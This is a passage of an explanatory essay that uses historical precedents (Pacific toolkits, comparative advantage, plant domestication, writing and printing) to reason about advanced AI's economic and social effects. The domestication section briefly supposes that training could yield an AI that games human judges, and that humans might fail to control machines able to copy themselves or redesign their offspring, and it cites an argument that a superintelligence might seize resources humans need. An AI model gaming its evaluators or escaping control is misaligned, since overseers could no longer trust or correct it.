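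The evidence that Tasmanians lost difficult skills is weak. But even if they never had the boomerangs and sewn canoes found on the mainland, isolation could have kept such things from reaching Tasmania, as Hanson's theory would predict.

### Fishing gear on Pacific islands

One island can't show whether the pattern is general. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) compared the fishing gear of ten Pacific island societies at about the time of early European contact. They recorded each society's population and whether it had much or little contact with others, then counted its tool types and the working parts in each tool. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored one part and a baited crab trap scored 16, as Matt Ridley explained in a newspaper column. The number of tool types ranged from 13 on Malekula to 71 in Hawaii, and smaller populations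 generally had fewer and simpler tools.

Ten societies is a small sample, and Hawaii is weak evidence for the effect of trade. It had 275,000 people but lies thousands of kilometres from other large populations, so it probably had many kinds of tools more because of its large population than because of outside contact.

Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food running out. Only two supported population size, Kline and Boyd's and a larger one of 45 small-scale societies that produced their own food. The larger study, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that bigger populations had more tools even after allowing for risk. *Tool use as adaptation* describes the opposite result among North American hunter-gatherers, whose toolkits seemed to depend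 on risk. Henrich and colleagues responded that such studies count the people in a group when they should count everyone the group exchanges information with. This criticism is fair, but it also means the negative studies aren't evidence for or against trade until somebody measures that contact.

Experimental results are also mixed. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger groups did better. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. Flight distances improved over successive generations only when each person saw one predecessor's work. Those with more to study may have been unable to keep track of it, which suggests that access to more ideas helps only if people can pick out the good ones.

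Vaesen and colleagues add that larger societies tend to have more specialists, and neither of the favourable studies allowed for this. Specialists spend longer practising, which could explain complex tools without Henrich's model. Trade encourages specialisation as well as copying, so it may still matter, but this objection makes it harder to tell how. Overall, the evidence suggests that contact helps groups acquire and keep technology. None of these studies measured whether trade came before a rise in growth, and larger, richer populations also have more to trade. It is therefore more likely that trade and growth reinforced each other than that trade started the process.

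### When does trade protect the weaker party?

Trade can benefit someone who is worse at everything, which is why some economists expect people to keep working alongside far more able machines. Comparative advantage, an idea associated with the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo, explains this benefit. It depends on how much of one good a person gives up to make another.

Suppose Ana can catch 10 fish or make 5 baskets in a day, while Ben can catch 2 fish or make 2 baskets. Ana is better at both, but she gives up 2 fish for each basket she makes, while Ben gives up only 1. If each fishes for five days and makes baskets for five, without trading, Ana has 50 fish and 25 baskets, and Ben has 10 of each. If Ben instead spends all ten days making baskets, he makes 20. Ana fishes for seven days, makes baskets for three, and trades him 15 fish for 10 baskets. Each then has as many baskets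 as before and 5 more fish.

| After ten days | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 fish, 25 baskets | 55 fish, 25 baskets |
| Ben | 10 fish, 10 baskets | 15 fish, 10 baskets |

Both traders are better off. Any price between 1 and 2 fish per basket would have benefited both, and comparative advantage does not determine which price they settle on. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes the same point about AI.

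Suppose next that Ana learns to make 40 baskets a day. In the time she takes to make one, she could catch a quarter of a fish, so she will give Ben at most half a fish for the two baskets he makes in a day. Ben can still do well by switching to fishing if he has access to the water. But if the fishing ground has room for only one person, its owner can earn far more by renting it to Ana than to Ben, because she catches five times as much there. Unless Ben is the owner, he has to live on what he gets for his baskets. If he needs one and a half fish a day to survive, he won't have enough to eat, even though he has a job and a comparative advantage.

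A reader commenting on *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem assumes the alternative to trade is being left alone, and that this assumption failed. The theorem therefore shows that Ben gains from trade only while he can still support himself without Ana, and it doesn't rule out that she could do better by taking what he has.

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) applied a similar argument to a whole economy. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task. In a standard model, output is *AL*<sup>*a*</sup>*K*<sup>*b*</sup>*W*<sup>*c*</sup>, where *A* is the level of technology, *L* labour, *K* capital such as factories and roads, and *W* land. Workers earn what one more worker would add to output. With *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, wages fall to about 6 per cent of their former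 level if machines increase the labour supply a thousandfold and nothing else changes. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only half, and doubling *A* would restore them.

Barnett accepts that better technology could keep wages up for many years. He expects them to fall eventually because invention must run into physical limits while land and energy stay scarce. In a Malthusian economy, wages cannot stay below what people need to survive, because the number of workers falls until pay recovers. Machines remove that floor if they can run on less energy than a person needs. He guessed a 1 in 3 chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These estimates cover only wages, and people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

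Some economists are more hopeful. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes Noah Smith, who thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs after AI surpasses them at everything. In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people are imperfect substitutes for AI, and that AI's owners will spend some of their gains on things people can make. He agrees that comparative advantage guarantees people work but not enough pay to eat, and he bases his forecast on how past technologies raised the demand for labour. His forecast may be right, but comparative advantage adds no support for it.

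Working with people may also have costs that simple models of trade leave out. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms in which people keep an advantage at individual tasks but AI is better at coordination. Adding people makes a firm better at tasks but harder to coordinate, and the losses from poor coordination grow with the firm's size. Once AI coordinates well enough, large AI firms undercut every firm that employs people, and wages fall to whatever people can get elsewhere. Although Smith's specialist needed a large market to earn a living, larger markets in this model drive the firms that employ people out of business and make the fall in wages sharper.

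### Would far more able machines trade with us?

People who doubt that AI systems would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks this overlooks how useful ants could be. A million of them would eat about $3 worth of sugar a day, and she guesses that for $5 they could keep a small cafeteria floor clean. We don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. AI systems can communicate with us, so this obstacle would not apply. But ants can do things we can't, and people may eventually have nothing comparable to offer a machine.

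Yudkowsky argues in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) that Europeans did not find it more profitable to trade peacefully with Native Americans and leave them their land, because their labour was not necessarily worth more than the land. Likewise, the sunlight that keeps people alive might be worth more to a superintelligence as a source of power than their labour. Several readers objected that he had shown only that trade does not guarantee our survival, and that an AI might spare people for other reasons, such as caring about them a little. In the discussion of *Comparative advantage and AI*, another reader rejected the suggestion that colonists had traded little with Native Americans. If that reader is right, the precedent is worse for the hopeful view, because Native Americans lost most of their land despite having something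 to trade.

Ben's best protection was to own the fishing ground, and people may likewise be safer owning land, energy or a share in the machines than relying on their labour. But ownership protects them only if the machines, or whoever controls them, respect the owner's rights.

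## What did domesticating plants and animals change, and how fast?

Traders could carry seeds and livestock only after some wild species had become domesticated. In domestication, plants and animals that live with people come to differ from their wild relatives and to depend on human care. Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014), in *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication*, distinguish it from cultivation, which means preparing soil and tending plants, and from agriculture, in which cultivation has become a society's main livelihood. Cultivation came first and agriculture last, often thousands of years later.

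Some writers on AI cite farming as an earlier jump in growth. Others use the relationship between people and their crops or herds as a model of how people and machines might live together.

### How a wild grass becomes a crop

When an ear of wild wheat or barley ripens, it shatters and drops its seeds on the ground. A mutation that keeps the ear whole is a handicap in the wild, because the seeds stay on the stalk, but an advantage in a farmed field. People who cut ripe stalks with a sickle mostly gather grain that hasn't fallen. If they keep sowing from that grain, each new field will have slightly more non-shattering plants, until eventually the crop can no longer sow itself.

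In *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies* (2014), Larson, Piperno and colleagues call this unconscious selection, Darwin's term, because the harvesters wanted grain and were not trying to breed a new plant. Crops also commonly developed bigger seeds, weaker chemical defences and seeds that sprout soon after planting. Animals became more docile and bred differently, and many developed floppy ears, new coat colours and smaller bodies. Early herders seem to have done little deliberate breeding of females.

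Deliberate choice probably mattered more for plants that people picked one at a time. One species of squash had lost its bitterness by 9,200 years ago, within about 800 years of the first evidence of its domestication. Rye and oats, by contrast, began as weeds among other crops, and farmers only later sowed them on purpose. This is one of seven routes to domestication that Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2025) describe in *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants*.

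### Why did farming begin so many times?

Domestication began independently in at least 11 regions, according to Larson and colleagues, and possibly in more than 20, according to Fuller's 2014 paper. The table gives some of the best-known cases. The date for Southwest Asia comes from Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026), *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, and the date for rice comes from *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice*. The other dates are from Fuller and colleagues.

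| Region | Crops | What the date marks | Years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | Wheat, barley | Non-shattering ears are dominant | 9,500–8,300 |
| Mexico | Maize | People process maize and no longer its wild relative | 8,700 |
| Northern China | Millets | Cultivated forms are widespread | 8,000–7,500 |
| Lower Yangtze, China | Rice | Non-shattering plants are dominant | 7,000 |
| New Guinea | Bananas, taro, yams | People plant in prepared plots | 7,000–6,400 |
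| Eastern North America | Several seed crops | Seeds have changed form | 4,500–4,000 |
| West Africa | Pearl millet | Non-shattering plants are dominant | 4,000 |

These dates mark different stages, so they don't show which region started first. But people who could not have learned from one another took up farming within a few thousand years, after our species had lived by hunting and gathering for more than 95 per cent of its existence. Changed conditions explain this better than a lucky discovery, which so many regions would be unlikely to make independently in such a small share of that time.

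A better climate made farming possible, but it did not determine when each region took it up. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger argue in *The Origins of Agriculture as a Natural Experiment in Cultural Evolution* that farming was impossible during the last ice age, when the air was dry and low in carbon dioxide and the climate swung sharply over short periods. People began to use plants more intensively soon after the climate improved, but some of the dates in the table fall thousands of years after the ice age ended.

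Researchers disagree about what caused farming to begin. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* attributes it to stronger seasons, which followed changes in the shape of Earth's orbit. Masterson, in *Agriculture arose from surplus, not hunger*, reports on a study that modelled ancient population densities and found one common cause everywhere. Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unravelling domestication* that no single cause can apply to places as different as tropical forests, deserts and high mountains.

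If advanced AI, like farming, depends on conditions such as cheap computing power, removing any one inventor would not delay it much. But several AI companies reaching the same result at about the same time would be weaker evidence for this than the history of farming is, because the companies can copy one another and early farmers in Mexico and China could not.

### Too slow for anyone to notice

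Archaeologists can measure the loss of shattering from the scars on ancient ears of grain. An ear that breaks apart by itself has smooth scars where the pieces separated, while a threshed ear has rough ones. By counting the two kinds at sites of different ages, Fuller and colleagues found that the change took at least 2,000 to 2,500 years in wheat, barley and rice. Larson and colleagues put it at 2,000 to 4,000 years.

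This change was too gradual for anyone to see by looking at a field. Suppose non-shattering plants rise from 10 to 90 per cent of a field over 2,000 harvests. Their ratio to the other plants goes from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase that requires growth of only 0.22 per cent a year. A farmer who began with equal numbers of each and brought in 40 harvests would end up with about 52 per cent non-shattering plants.

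Researchers used to think domestication was much faster. *Human-Plant Coevolution* explains that early finds from the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land in Southwest Asia where wheat and barley originated, seemed to show a rapid transition driven by strong human selection. Some estimates put it at only 100 to 200 years. A much larger collection of plant remains has since persuaded most specialists, though not all, that the change was slower. *When half is more than the whole* warns against a simple reading of the proportions of wild and domesticated ears. The warning is reasonable because people with a domesticated crop could have kept gathering wild grain, and their rubbish would then have made the change look slower than it was.

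Larger seeds are even harder to interpret. Whitlam and colleagues measured barley from two sites in southern Jordan. At one, el-Hemmeh, the average grain was 2.40 millimetres across when the plants were still wild and 2.47 millimetres nearly two thousand years later, when they were domesticated. Most of the size supposedly due to domestication was already present in the wild plants. Chemical traces showed that bigger grains had tended to get more water, though water explained only about a quarter of the variation in size. So some of the change that archaeologists had attributed to inheritance was a response to growing conditions.

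Fuller and colleagues found that plants under domestication evolved at about the same rate as wild species do. The slow domestication of cereals is consistent with Vinge's view that people can outpace natural selection by testing ideas in their heads. It shows, however, that people can cause an enormous change without using that ability when they don't know what they are changing.

The same events look sudden over a longer period. Bogucki points out in *Early Agricultural Societies* that people and their ancestors foraged for several million years, and that farming has replaced foraging around the world in roughly the last 10,000. But at Hanson's 900-year doubling time for farmers, output would have grown by only 4 per cent over a 50-year life.

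### Did foragers learn to farm?

Farming could have spread because foragers copied their neighbours, or because farmers moved in and had more children. Archaeologists argued about this for decades, since pots and seeds don't show who used them. Ancient DNA can help because the first farmers in Europe came from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, and differed genetically from the foragers already there. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* reports that Europe's early farming populations had roughly 80 per cent farmer and 20 per cent forager ancestry.

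We can't tell from these percentages alone how many foragers took up farming, because some forager ancestry could have come from marriage. In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (2025), LaPolice, Williams and Huber simulated people who moved, had children, competed for food and sometimes learned to farm from a neighbour. They then looked for the settings that best matched the DNA of 618 early European farmers and the speed of the expansion, about one kilometre a year.

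The best-fitting model had very little learning or marriage between farmers and foragers. In that model, fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager to farming in any year. The speed of the expansion is almost no help in determining whether farmers also taught foragers, because farmers who only migrated could advance just as fast. LaPolice and colleagues warn that ancestry can mislead too, since migration does not always replace most of the earlier population.

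Europe, where migrants brought farming, may not be typical. In Anatolia, local foragers took up farming, and their descendants carried it west. Where farming spread by migration, farmers outnumbered the people already living there, most of whom did not benefit from the new technology.

### More food and harder lives

Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, found that farming produced less food per hour of work than foraging. This counts against the obvious reason to take up farming, that it gives more food for less work. He used data on recent foragers and on farmers who used only hand tools, counted all the work, including threshing and grinding, and subtracted the grain lost in storage or kept for seed. Farming yielded about 1,041 kilocalories per hour and foraging about 1,662. At these rates, someone who needed 5,000 kilocalories a day to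 feed two people would have to forage for three hours or farm for nearly five.

Bowles also adjusted for risk. A failed harvest can leave a whole village short of food for a year, with neighbours unable to help one another, while a forager's bad luck may last only a day. He estimated that this risk was equivalent to farmers losing 8 per cent of their food and foragers losing 2 per cent. When he also allowed for the wait between sowing and eating, the return to farming fell to 58 per cent of the return to foraging.

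Recent people are an imperfect guide to those of 11,000 years ago, but most of the likely errors make farming look better. The farmers in the data had metal tools and crops improved over thousands of years, and farmers had long since driven most foragers off the best land. The bigger problem is that the forager figures are few and vary widely. The gap is statistically significant in one test (*p* < 0.005) but falls just short of significance in another (*p* = 0.078). The evidence that early farming was not clearly more productive than foraging is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was less productive. The archaeologist Brian Fagan told Associated Press, in *Why the switch from foraging to farming?* (2011), that researchers had already suspected as much.

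Skeletons suggest that farmers also had worse health. According to *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, the first farmers were shorter than foragers and had more joint disease, which suggests that they ate less and worked harder. But Bowles noted in New Scientist (2011) that farmers could have caught more diseases even if they produced plenty of food, because they lived close to one another and to their animals.

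Jared Diamond drew the best-known conclusion from such evidence in a 1987 magazine essay, *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*. He blamed farming for poor diets, epidemics and deep social inequality. One of his examples was that the average height of men in Greece and Turkey fell from 5 feet 9 inches at the end of the ice age to 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BC.

There are several objections to Diamond's verdict that farming was a mistake. Migrants brought farming to Greece, so some of the difference in height could reflect different ancestry. Signs of illness in bones are also ambiguous. A disease marks a skeleton only if it lasts for some time, so a person who died of it quickly may look healthier than one who survived for years. The word "mistake" also implies a choice, and it is hard to find one in a change that took millennia. Finally, the verdict depends on whose lives we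 count. Many people today are healthier and richer than any forager was, but the hundreds of generations in between didn't share those benefits. DeLong (2026), in the course outline *WEEK 2*, describes life for most people from 5000 BC to AD 1500 as "nasty, brutish, and short", and says that better technology led to more people rather than better lives.

### Why could people not go back?

Farmers could be sicker than foragers and still have more children. W. W. Norton's *The Origins of Agriculture* explains that settled parents did not have to carry infants long distances and could wean them earlier on gruel made from seeds. Mothers then became fertile again sooner.

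Small differences in family size are enough for farmers to greatly outnumber foragers. If forager couples raise an average of 2 children who go on to have families of their own, and farmer couples raise 2.1, the number of foragers stays the same while the number of farmers grows about 130-fold in 100 generations, given enough land. Once land runs short, the extra people have to share what it produces, as in any Malthusian economy, so the population can grow even if no individual ever becomes better off.

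Bowles explains why people might take the first steps toward farming anyway. A family of foragers spends some of its time on excellent food and some on food that is barely worth collecting. If its worst hours bring in 800 kilocalories each and an hour of gardening would bring in 1,000, a small garden is worth planting, even though foraging is better on average. But the family gives up its worst foraging first, so as the garden grows, it has less and less reason to replace the foraging that remains. Bowles's reasoning therefore doesn't explain why people switched entirely to farming.

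He suggests competition between groups. Local conditions would have made farming worthwhile in a few places, and those groups grew. Stored grain and livestock are easy to steal, which could have led farmers to invest in weapons. With weapons and greater numbers, they could then take land from their neighbours. WGBH's *Why humans took up farming* (2013) covers a later theory of his, in which private ownership is central. This makes sense, because there is little point in tending a crop for months if anyone can take it when it ripens. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?* describes a separate study which also concluded that farming could emerge without being more productive.

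By the time farming was the main source of food, returning to foraging would have meant losing most of the population. The model by LaPolice and colleagues assumes that land can hold 20 times as many farmers as foragers. At that ratio, a district with 1,000 farmers would support only 50 foragers, and they would find less game because larger settled populations had thinned out the big animals. Farmers who returned to foraging also risked losing their land to other farmers.

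Societies became locked into farming slowly. In eastern North America, people had several domesticated seed crops by 4,000 years ago but relied more on wild nuts for another 2,000 years. Many societies combined a little farming with foraging for very long periods. Farming became hard to abandon because of the population it supported and the neighbouring societies it produced, both of which took time to develop.

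### Are we the farmers or the crop?

Domestication can also serve as a model of relations between unequal minds. In the optimistic version, people domesticate AI. Yudkowsky has compared training an AI with natural selection, which favoured humans who had many offspring yet produced people who use contraception. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can choose what they reward. He thought that people bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would plausibly have both qualities across the current range of human ability. He held this view tentatively and expected such breeding to fail eventually, at abilities far beyond ours.

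The history of domestication gives some support to Christiano, since people did make dangerous animals docile. But it also shows that selection favours whatever survives it, which may differ from what the selector wants. Early harvesters wanted food, but their harvesting also produced plants that could not reproduce without people. An AI developer who rewards answers that human judges like may similarly get a system that is good at pleasing judges. The barley from Jordan suggests that a good trait may also depend on the conditions in which it appeared. Tameness is not always permanent either. Larson and colleagues note that domestic pigs readily go wild again and come to resemble their ancestors in many ways.

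The comparison fails most seriously over power, because no herder had to control an animal that could understand the breeding programme, copy itself or design its own offspring. People have controlled less intelligent animals for thousands of years, but we can infer little from that about whether they could control machines more intelligent than themselves.

In the pessimistic version of the analogy, people become domesticated. In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari likens people who mainly produce data for computer systems to cows bred for milk. He had earlier argued that wheat domesticated humans, who gave up an easier life to look after it.

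Harari's claim that wheat domesticated people agrees with how some specialists now use the term. Gillis and colleagues prefer to say that a species evolved domestication traits rather than that people domesticated it, and they discuss a definition broad enough to include rats and body lice. On this view, domestication doesn't require intent, and the more intelligent party is not always in control. People could come to depend on AI in the same way, without any machine planning it.

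AI would domesticate people biologically far too slowly to matter. The 2,000 generations that changed wheat took about 2,000 years, but 2,000 human generations take about 50,000. AI would have to domesticate people through their habits, skills and institutions, which can change within one lifetime and can sometimes change back. The comparison may also be too hopeful, because farmers protect their crops and herds only while these are useful. If people had nothing useful to machines, they would be like the wild animals whose land the farmers took.

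Unlike people watching AI develop today, the first farmers could not have known what was happening. Fuller and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that no community could have fully anticipated effects that built up over millennia. AI systems change noticeably within a few years, so people can compare old versions with new ones and argue about where the changes lead. But that doesn't remove the pressure of competition, since foragers who had foreseen everything would still have had to live beside farmers with 20 times their numbers.

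## Did writing change how people think, or how fast knowledge grows?

Farmers who store grain need to know how much they have and who owes what to whom. In southern Mesopotamia, now in Iraq, people kept these accounts in clay. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat traced the first written signs to small clay tokens that people had counted with for thousands of years. By about 3300 BC, officials in the city of Uruk were marking tablets with numbers and signs for goods. Most surviving tablets from this period are accounts of goods such as barley, beer and sheep. Literature came centuries later.

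Pictures of goods are enough for keeping accounts, but names and abstract ideas are hard to draw. Scribes solved this by using some signs for their sounds. In Sumerian, *ti* meant both "arrow" and "life", so a scribe could write either word by drawing an arrow (Goody and Watt, 1963, *The Consequences of Literacy*). This eventually allowed people to write down anything they could say.

People in China and Mesoamerica also invented writing, apparently independently, by about 1200 BC in China and during the first millennium BC in Mesoamerica. Egyptian writing is nearly as old as Mesopotamian, and scholars disagree about whether the Egyptians borrowed the idea. That makes three or four independent inventions, compared with at least 11 for farming. The Inca ran a large state without writing, keeping records on knotted cords. The alphabet may have been invented only once. According to Goody and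 Watt, every known alphabet descends from scripts that speakers of Semitic languages developed in the second millennium BC.

For most of the history of writing, few people could read. A scribe had to learn at least 600 signs for Assyrian cuneiform, about the same for Egyptian hieroglyphs, and 3,000 for basic literacy in Chinese. Scribes also had reasons to keep their skill to themselves. One Egyptian text advises its reader to learn to write because scribes escape manual labour and give the orders. Even kings relied on scribes. Ashurbanipal, in the seventh century BC, boasted of being the first Babylonian king to master the skill.

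Writing could disappear. The Greeks of the Mycenaean age used a script mainly to run their palaces, and when the palaces collapsed in the twelfth century BC, the script fell out of use. Greeks did not write again until they adapted a Semitic alphabet about four centuries later. Goody and Watt thought that the Greek city states of the sixth and fifth centuries BC were the first societies that were literate as a whole, though they acknowledged that the extent of Greek literacy was debated. By their dating, mass literacy came more than 2,500 years after the invention of writing.

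### Did writing change thought itself?

Goody, an anthropologist, and Watt, a literary scholar, argued that writing changed how people understood the past. Where nobody writes, people pass on their traditions in conversation and tend to forget whatever no longer matters. In Gonja, a state in northern Ghana, people around 1900 said the founder had seven sons, one for each division whose chief could become king. Sixty years later, after two of the divisions had disappeared, people said he had five sons.

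This could happen without anyone lying, and people could not have noticed it without a record of the earlier version. British officials in Nigeria made such a record when they wrote down the long genealogies that the Tiv cited in court. Forty years later, their successors were still consulting the lists. The Tiv had meanwhile adjusted their genealogies to fit changes in their society, and they insisted that the lists were wrong.

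Goody and Watt thought that written records forced the Greeks to face such contradictions. Soon after the alphabet spread, Hecataeus complained that the Greeks' many stories were ridiculous. Later, Thucydides rejected an earlier writer's dates for prehistoric Athens and relied on eyewitnesses and his own notes. In a more general explanation, reproduced in New Learning Online's *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, Goody later argued that writing makes speech last long enough for people to examine it, which encourages criticism, scepticism and logic.

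The "literacy hypothesis" is the psychologist David Olson's name for the idea that new means of communication, especially writing, caused large changes in thought and society. Some of its supporters went further than Goody. In *The Alphabetic Mind*, Havelock (1986) claimed that over three or four centuries the alphabet transformed what Greeks could say and think. Ong wrote in *Orality and Literacy* that "more than any other single invention writing has transformed human consciousness". He believed that literate people think differently even when composing something to say aloud.

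Goody and Watt's claim is mainly about what a society can do with a collection of texts, while Ong's is about what happens in the mind of a person who learns to write. Goody said from the start that literacy's effects depended on the society, but Cole and Cole (2006) point out in *Rethinking the Goody Myth* that both admirers and critics have treated him as if he thought literacy transformed societies by itself. To explain the changes in Greece, he and Watt also cited reviving trade, cheap Egyptian papyrus and the lack of a strong central government. This makes their account more believable but harder to test, because the alphabet arrived along with several other plausible causes. Kathleen Gough's studies of China and India led her to doubt that literacy always makes people question authority or turn myth into history. Goody accepted her correction and agreed that literacy was at most a necessary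 condition for such changes.

Plato worried that writing would make people's minds worse. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who promises King Thamus that writing will improve people's memory and make them wiser. The king replies that people who rely on written marks will stop exercising their memories. They will also read about many things without being taught them, and so will seem to know a great deal while knowing almost nothing. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a text gets no explanation, only the same words again.

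The king in Plato's *Phaedrus* may have been right that writing weakens individual memory. But a library can preserve facts that every living person has forgotten, so a society's knowledge may grow even as its members remember less.

### What did the Vai study find?

It is hard to test whether literacy changes how people think because most people learn to read at school, where they also learn many other things. In one study in Senegal, schoolchildren were better than unschooled children at sorting pictures in several ways and explaining their choices. The psychologist Patricia Greenfield suggested that written language had taught them to think abstractly. But their advantage could also have come from their years at school answering the kinds of questions psychologists ask.

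Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, found a way to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling among the Vai of Liberia. The Vai had invented a script about 150 years earlier, in which each character stands for a syllable. Between 20 and 25 per cent of Vai men could use it, and they usually learned it from a friend or relative. Others could read Arabic (about 16 per cent), mostly to study the Qur'an, or English (about 6 per cent), which they learned at school. These last two figures come from LCHC's *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history by Cole's research group. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare people who had learned to read without going to school, people who had gone to school, and people who had done neither.

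Scribner and Cole first gave more than 700 adults questionnaires and tests, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those behind the earlier claims. People with more schooling did better, but people who could read only Vai did no better than people who could not read at all. Scribner and Cole then tested whether literacy had made people more aware of language, for example by asking them to define words or explain what was wrong with a sentence. Vai readers were slightly better at a few of these tasks. Doing well on one task hardly predicted doing well on another, which suggests that the tasks did not measure one general awareness of language.

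Next, Scribner and Cole watched how people used the script and designed tasks that needed the same skills. The Vai wrote letters, kept business accounts and listed the gifts that guests brought to funerals. To test whether people could think about what a distant reader doesn't know, as a letter writer must, they taught them a board game in which two players race counters across coloured stripes. They then asked them to explain it without the board, first in person and then in a dictated letter. Vai readers gave much more of the necessary information both times. They also usually began by saying what kind of game it was, much as Vai letter writers begin by stating their purpose.

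Another task was based on the difficulty of reading the script, which has no spaces between words and doesn't mark tone. Tone can change a word's meaning, so readers try out different pronunciations until the syllables make sense. When the researchers played recorded sentences one syllable at a time, advanced readers understood them best, but they had no advantage when the recordings paused between whole words.

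| Task | Similar everyday use of the script | Advantage of Vai readers over non-readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting objects, verbal reasoning | None | None |
| Explaining grammatical mistakes | Discussing whether a letter is in proper Vai | Small |
| Understanding speech broken into syllables | Working out unspaced text | Clear, but only for advanced readers |
| Explaining a new game | Writing to someone far away | Large |

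Scribner and Cole reported the full study in a 1981 book, *The Psychology of Literacy*. According to Spinuzzi's *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy* (2018), they concluded that literacy changes particular skills but not thinking in general. Living in a town was the only factor consistently linked to sorting objects by category.

The study is strong evidence against the claim that learning to write makes a person a more abstract thinker. People weren't randomly assigned to learn the script, so those who were already good at explaining things may have been more likely to learn it. This could account for some of the Vai readers' advantage in the game task. It can't easily explain why they did no better on the general tests, since if abler people had chosen to learn, the readers' scores would, if anything, have been higher.

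The evidence against Goody and Watt's historical claim is much weaker. The Vai mostly used writing for short practical texts and had no tradition of writing for a wide public. Scribner and Cole expected literacy skills to become more general in societies that used writing for more purposes, and they warned against confusing literacy's effects on a person with its effects over the course of history. Scholars' ability to compare texts written centuries apart could still matter a great deal, even if learning to read doesn't change how any one of them thinks. If so, writing is a precedent for a better way of storing and checking knowledge, but a poor one for a sudden improvement in intelligence.

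### Did printing make cities grow?

If writing works through what people can store and compare, its effects should grow when texts become cheaper. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. Jeremiah Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) compares cities that had presses by the end of the fifteenth century with otherwise similar cities that did not. Dittmar found that the cities with presses grew 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600. For example, if a city without a press grew by 30 per cent, a similar city with one would have grown by about 48 per cent.

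Printers might have chosen cities that were already doing well, so Dittmar checked how fast the cities had been growing before they had presses. The cities that adopted printing early had not been growing faster than the others. But printers could still have been good at predicting which cities would grow next.

To deal with this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz as what economists call an instrument. At first few people knew how to cast the type, and their knowledge spread outwards from Mainz, so cities closer to it tended to get presses sooner. If distance from Mainz affected later growth only through printing, he could use it to isolate the part of each city's head start that was unrelated to its prospects. These estimates also supported an effect of printing.

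The method depends on that "only". The Protestant Reformation also began in Germany, and it could have affected nearby cities in the sixteenth century independently of the press, though printing helped it spread. Still, the comparison with earlier growth and the instrument reduce the risk of different errors, and both suggest that printing had an effect. The evidence that printing affected the economy is therefore much better than any we have for writing.

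This is still evidence about cities, not about Europe's total output. People may have moved to printing cities from places that then grew more slowly. Dittmar studied the growth of individual cities partly because, as he noted, economists had found no effect of printing in figures for whole economies.

### If writing caused industry, why did growth wait?

The first written tablets appeared about 5,000 years before the industrial revolution. In an online exchange with Nick Szabo, Hanson said that anyone who attributes industry to writing has to explain why writing did so little for growth before 1800 and so much afterwards. He thought the explanation would require a strong threshold effect, meaning that writing mattered only once there was enough of it.

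Szabo answered that the effect could also have been delayed. The rapid spread of books and literacy in western Europe after the mid-fifteenth century could have set off a slow but accelerating series of innovations in science and technology, and perhaps in law and business, that eventually led to the industrial revolution.

Szabo's delay works better if it starts with printing than with writing in Mesopotamia. Suppose writing at first added only 0.001 percentage points to annual growth, and that this contribution doubled every 500 years. After 5,000 years it would add about 1 percentage point a year, enough to matter a great deal. But 500 years earlier it would already have added half as much, enough to double output in about 135 years, whereas Hanson estimates that doubling took about 900 years in the farming era. A delay starting in Mesopotamia therefore implies fast growth in the Middle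 Ages, which didn't happen.

If the delay starts in 1450, the growth rate has to rise from Hanson's farming rate of about 0.08 per cent a year to 1 per cent by 1800. It would have to double about once a century, which is quick but not absurd. In that case, the cause is cheap books and many readers, and writing is only one of the things that made them possible.

China is a problem for this version too. Szabo agreed with a reader that any explanation of the industrial revolution must include something China did not have much earlier, and China had printing long before Europe. He pointed out that printing there did not lead to a rapid rise in literacy sustained over centuries. This might be because the state controlled printing, whereas independent printers competed across Europe, or because Chinese characters were harder to print than the Roman alphabet. Both explanations are plausible, but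 neither describes an effect of writing alone.

The threshold answer would be more convincing if somebody could say where the threshold lies. Widespread literacy can't be enough by itself if Goody and Watt were right that Greece had it, because the Greek city states did not industrialise. Printing can't be enough either, because China had it for centuries before industrialising. Perhaps growth needed both, along with commercial printers and networks of experimenters, but we can fit almost any history by adding conditions until only western Europe meets them.

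Writing seems to have helped make industry possible without determining when it would happen. Engineers could hardly have built on one another's work across countries and generations without texts and drawings. Using writing as a precedent for AI therefore calls for caution about timing, because a new knowledge technology could take centuries or thousands of years to affect growth.

### Is AI more like language than steam?

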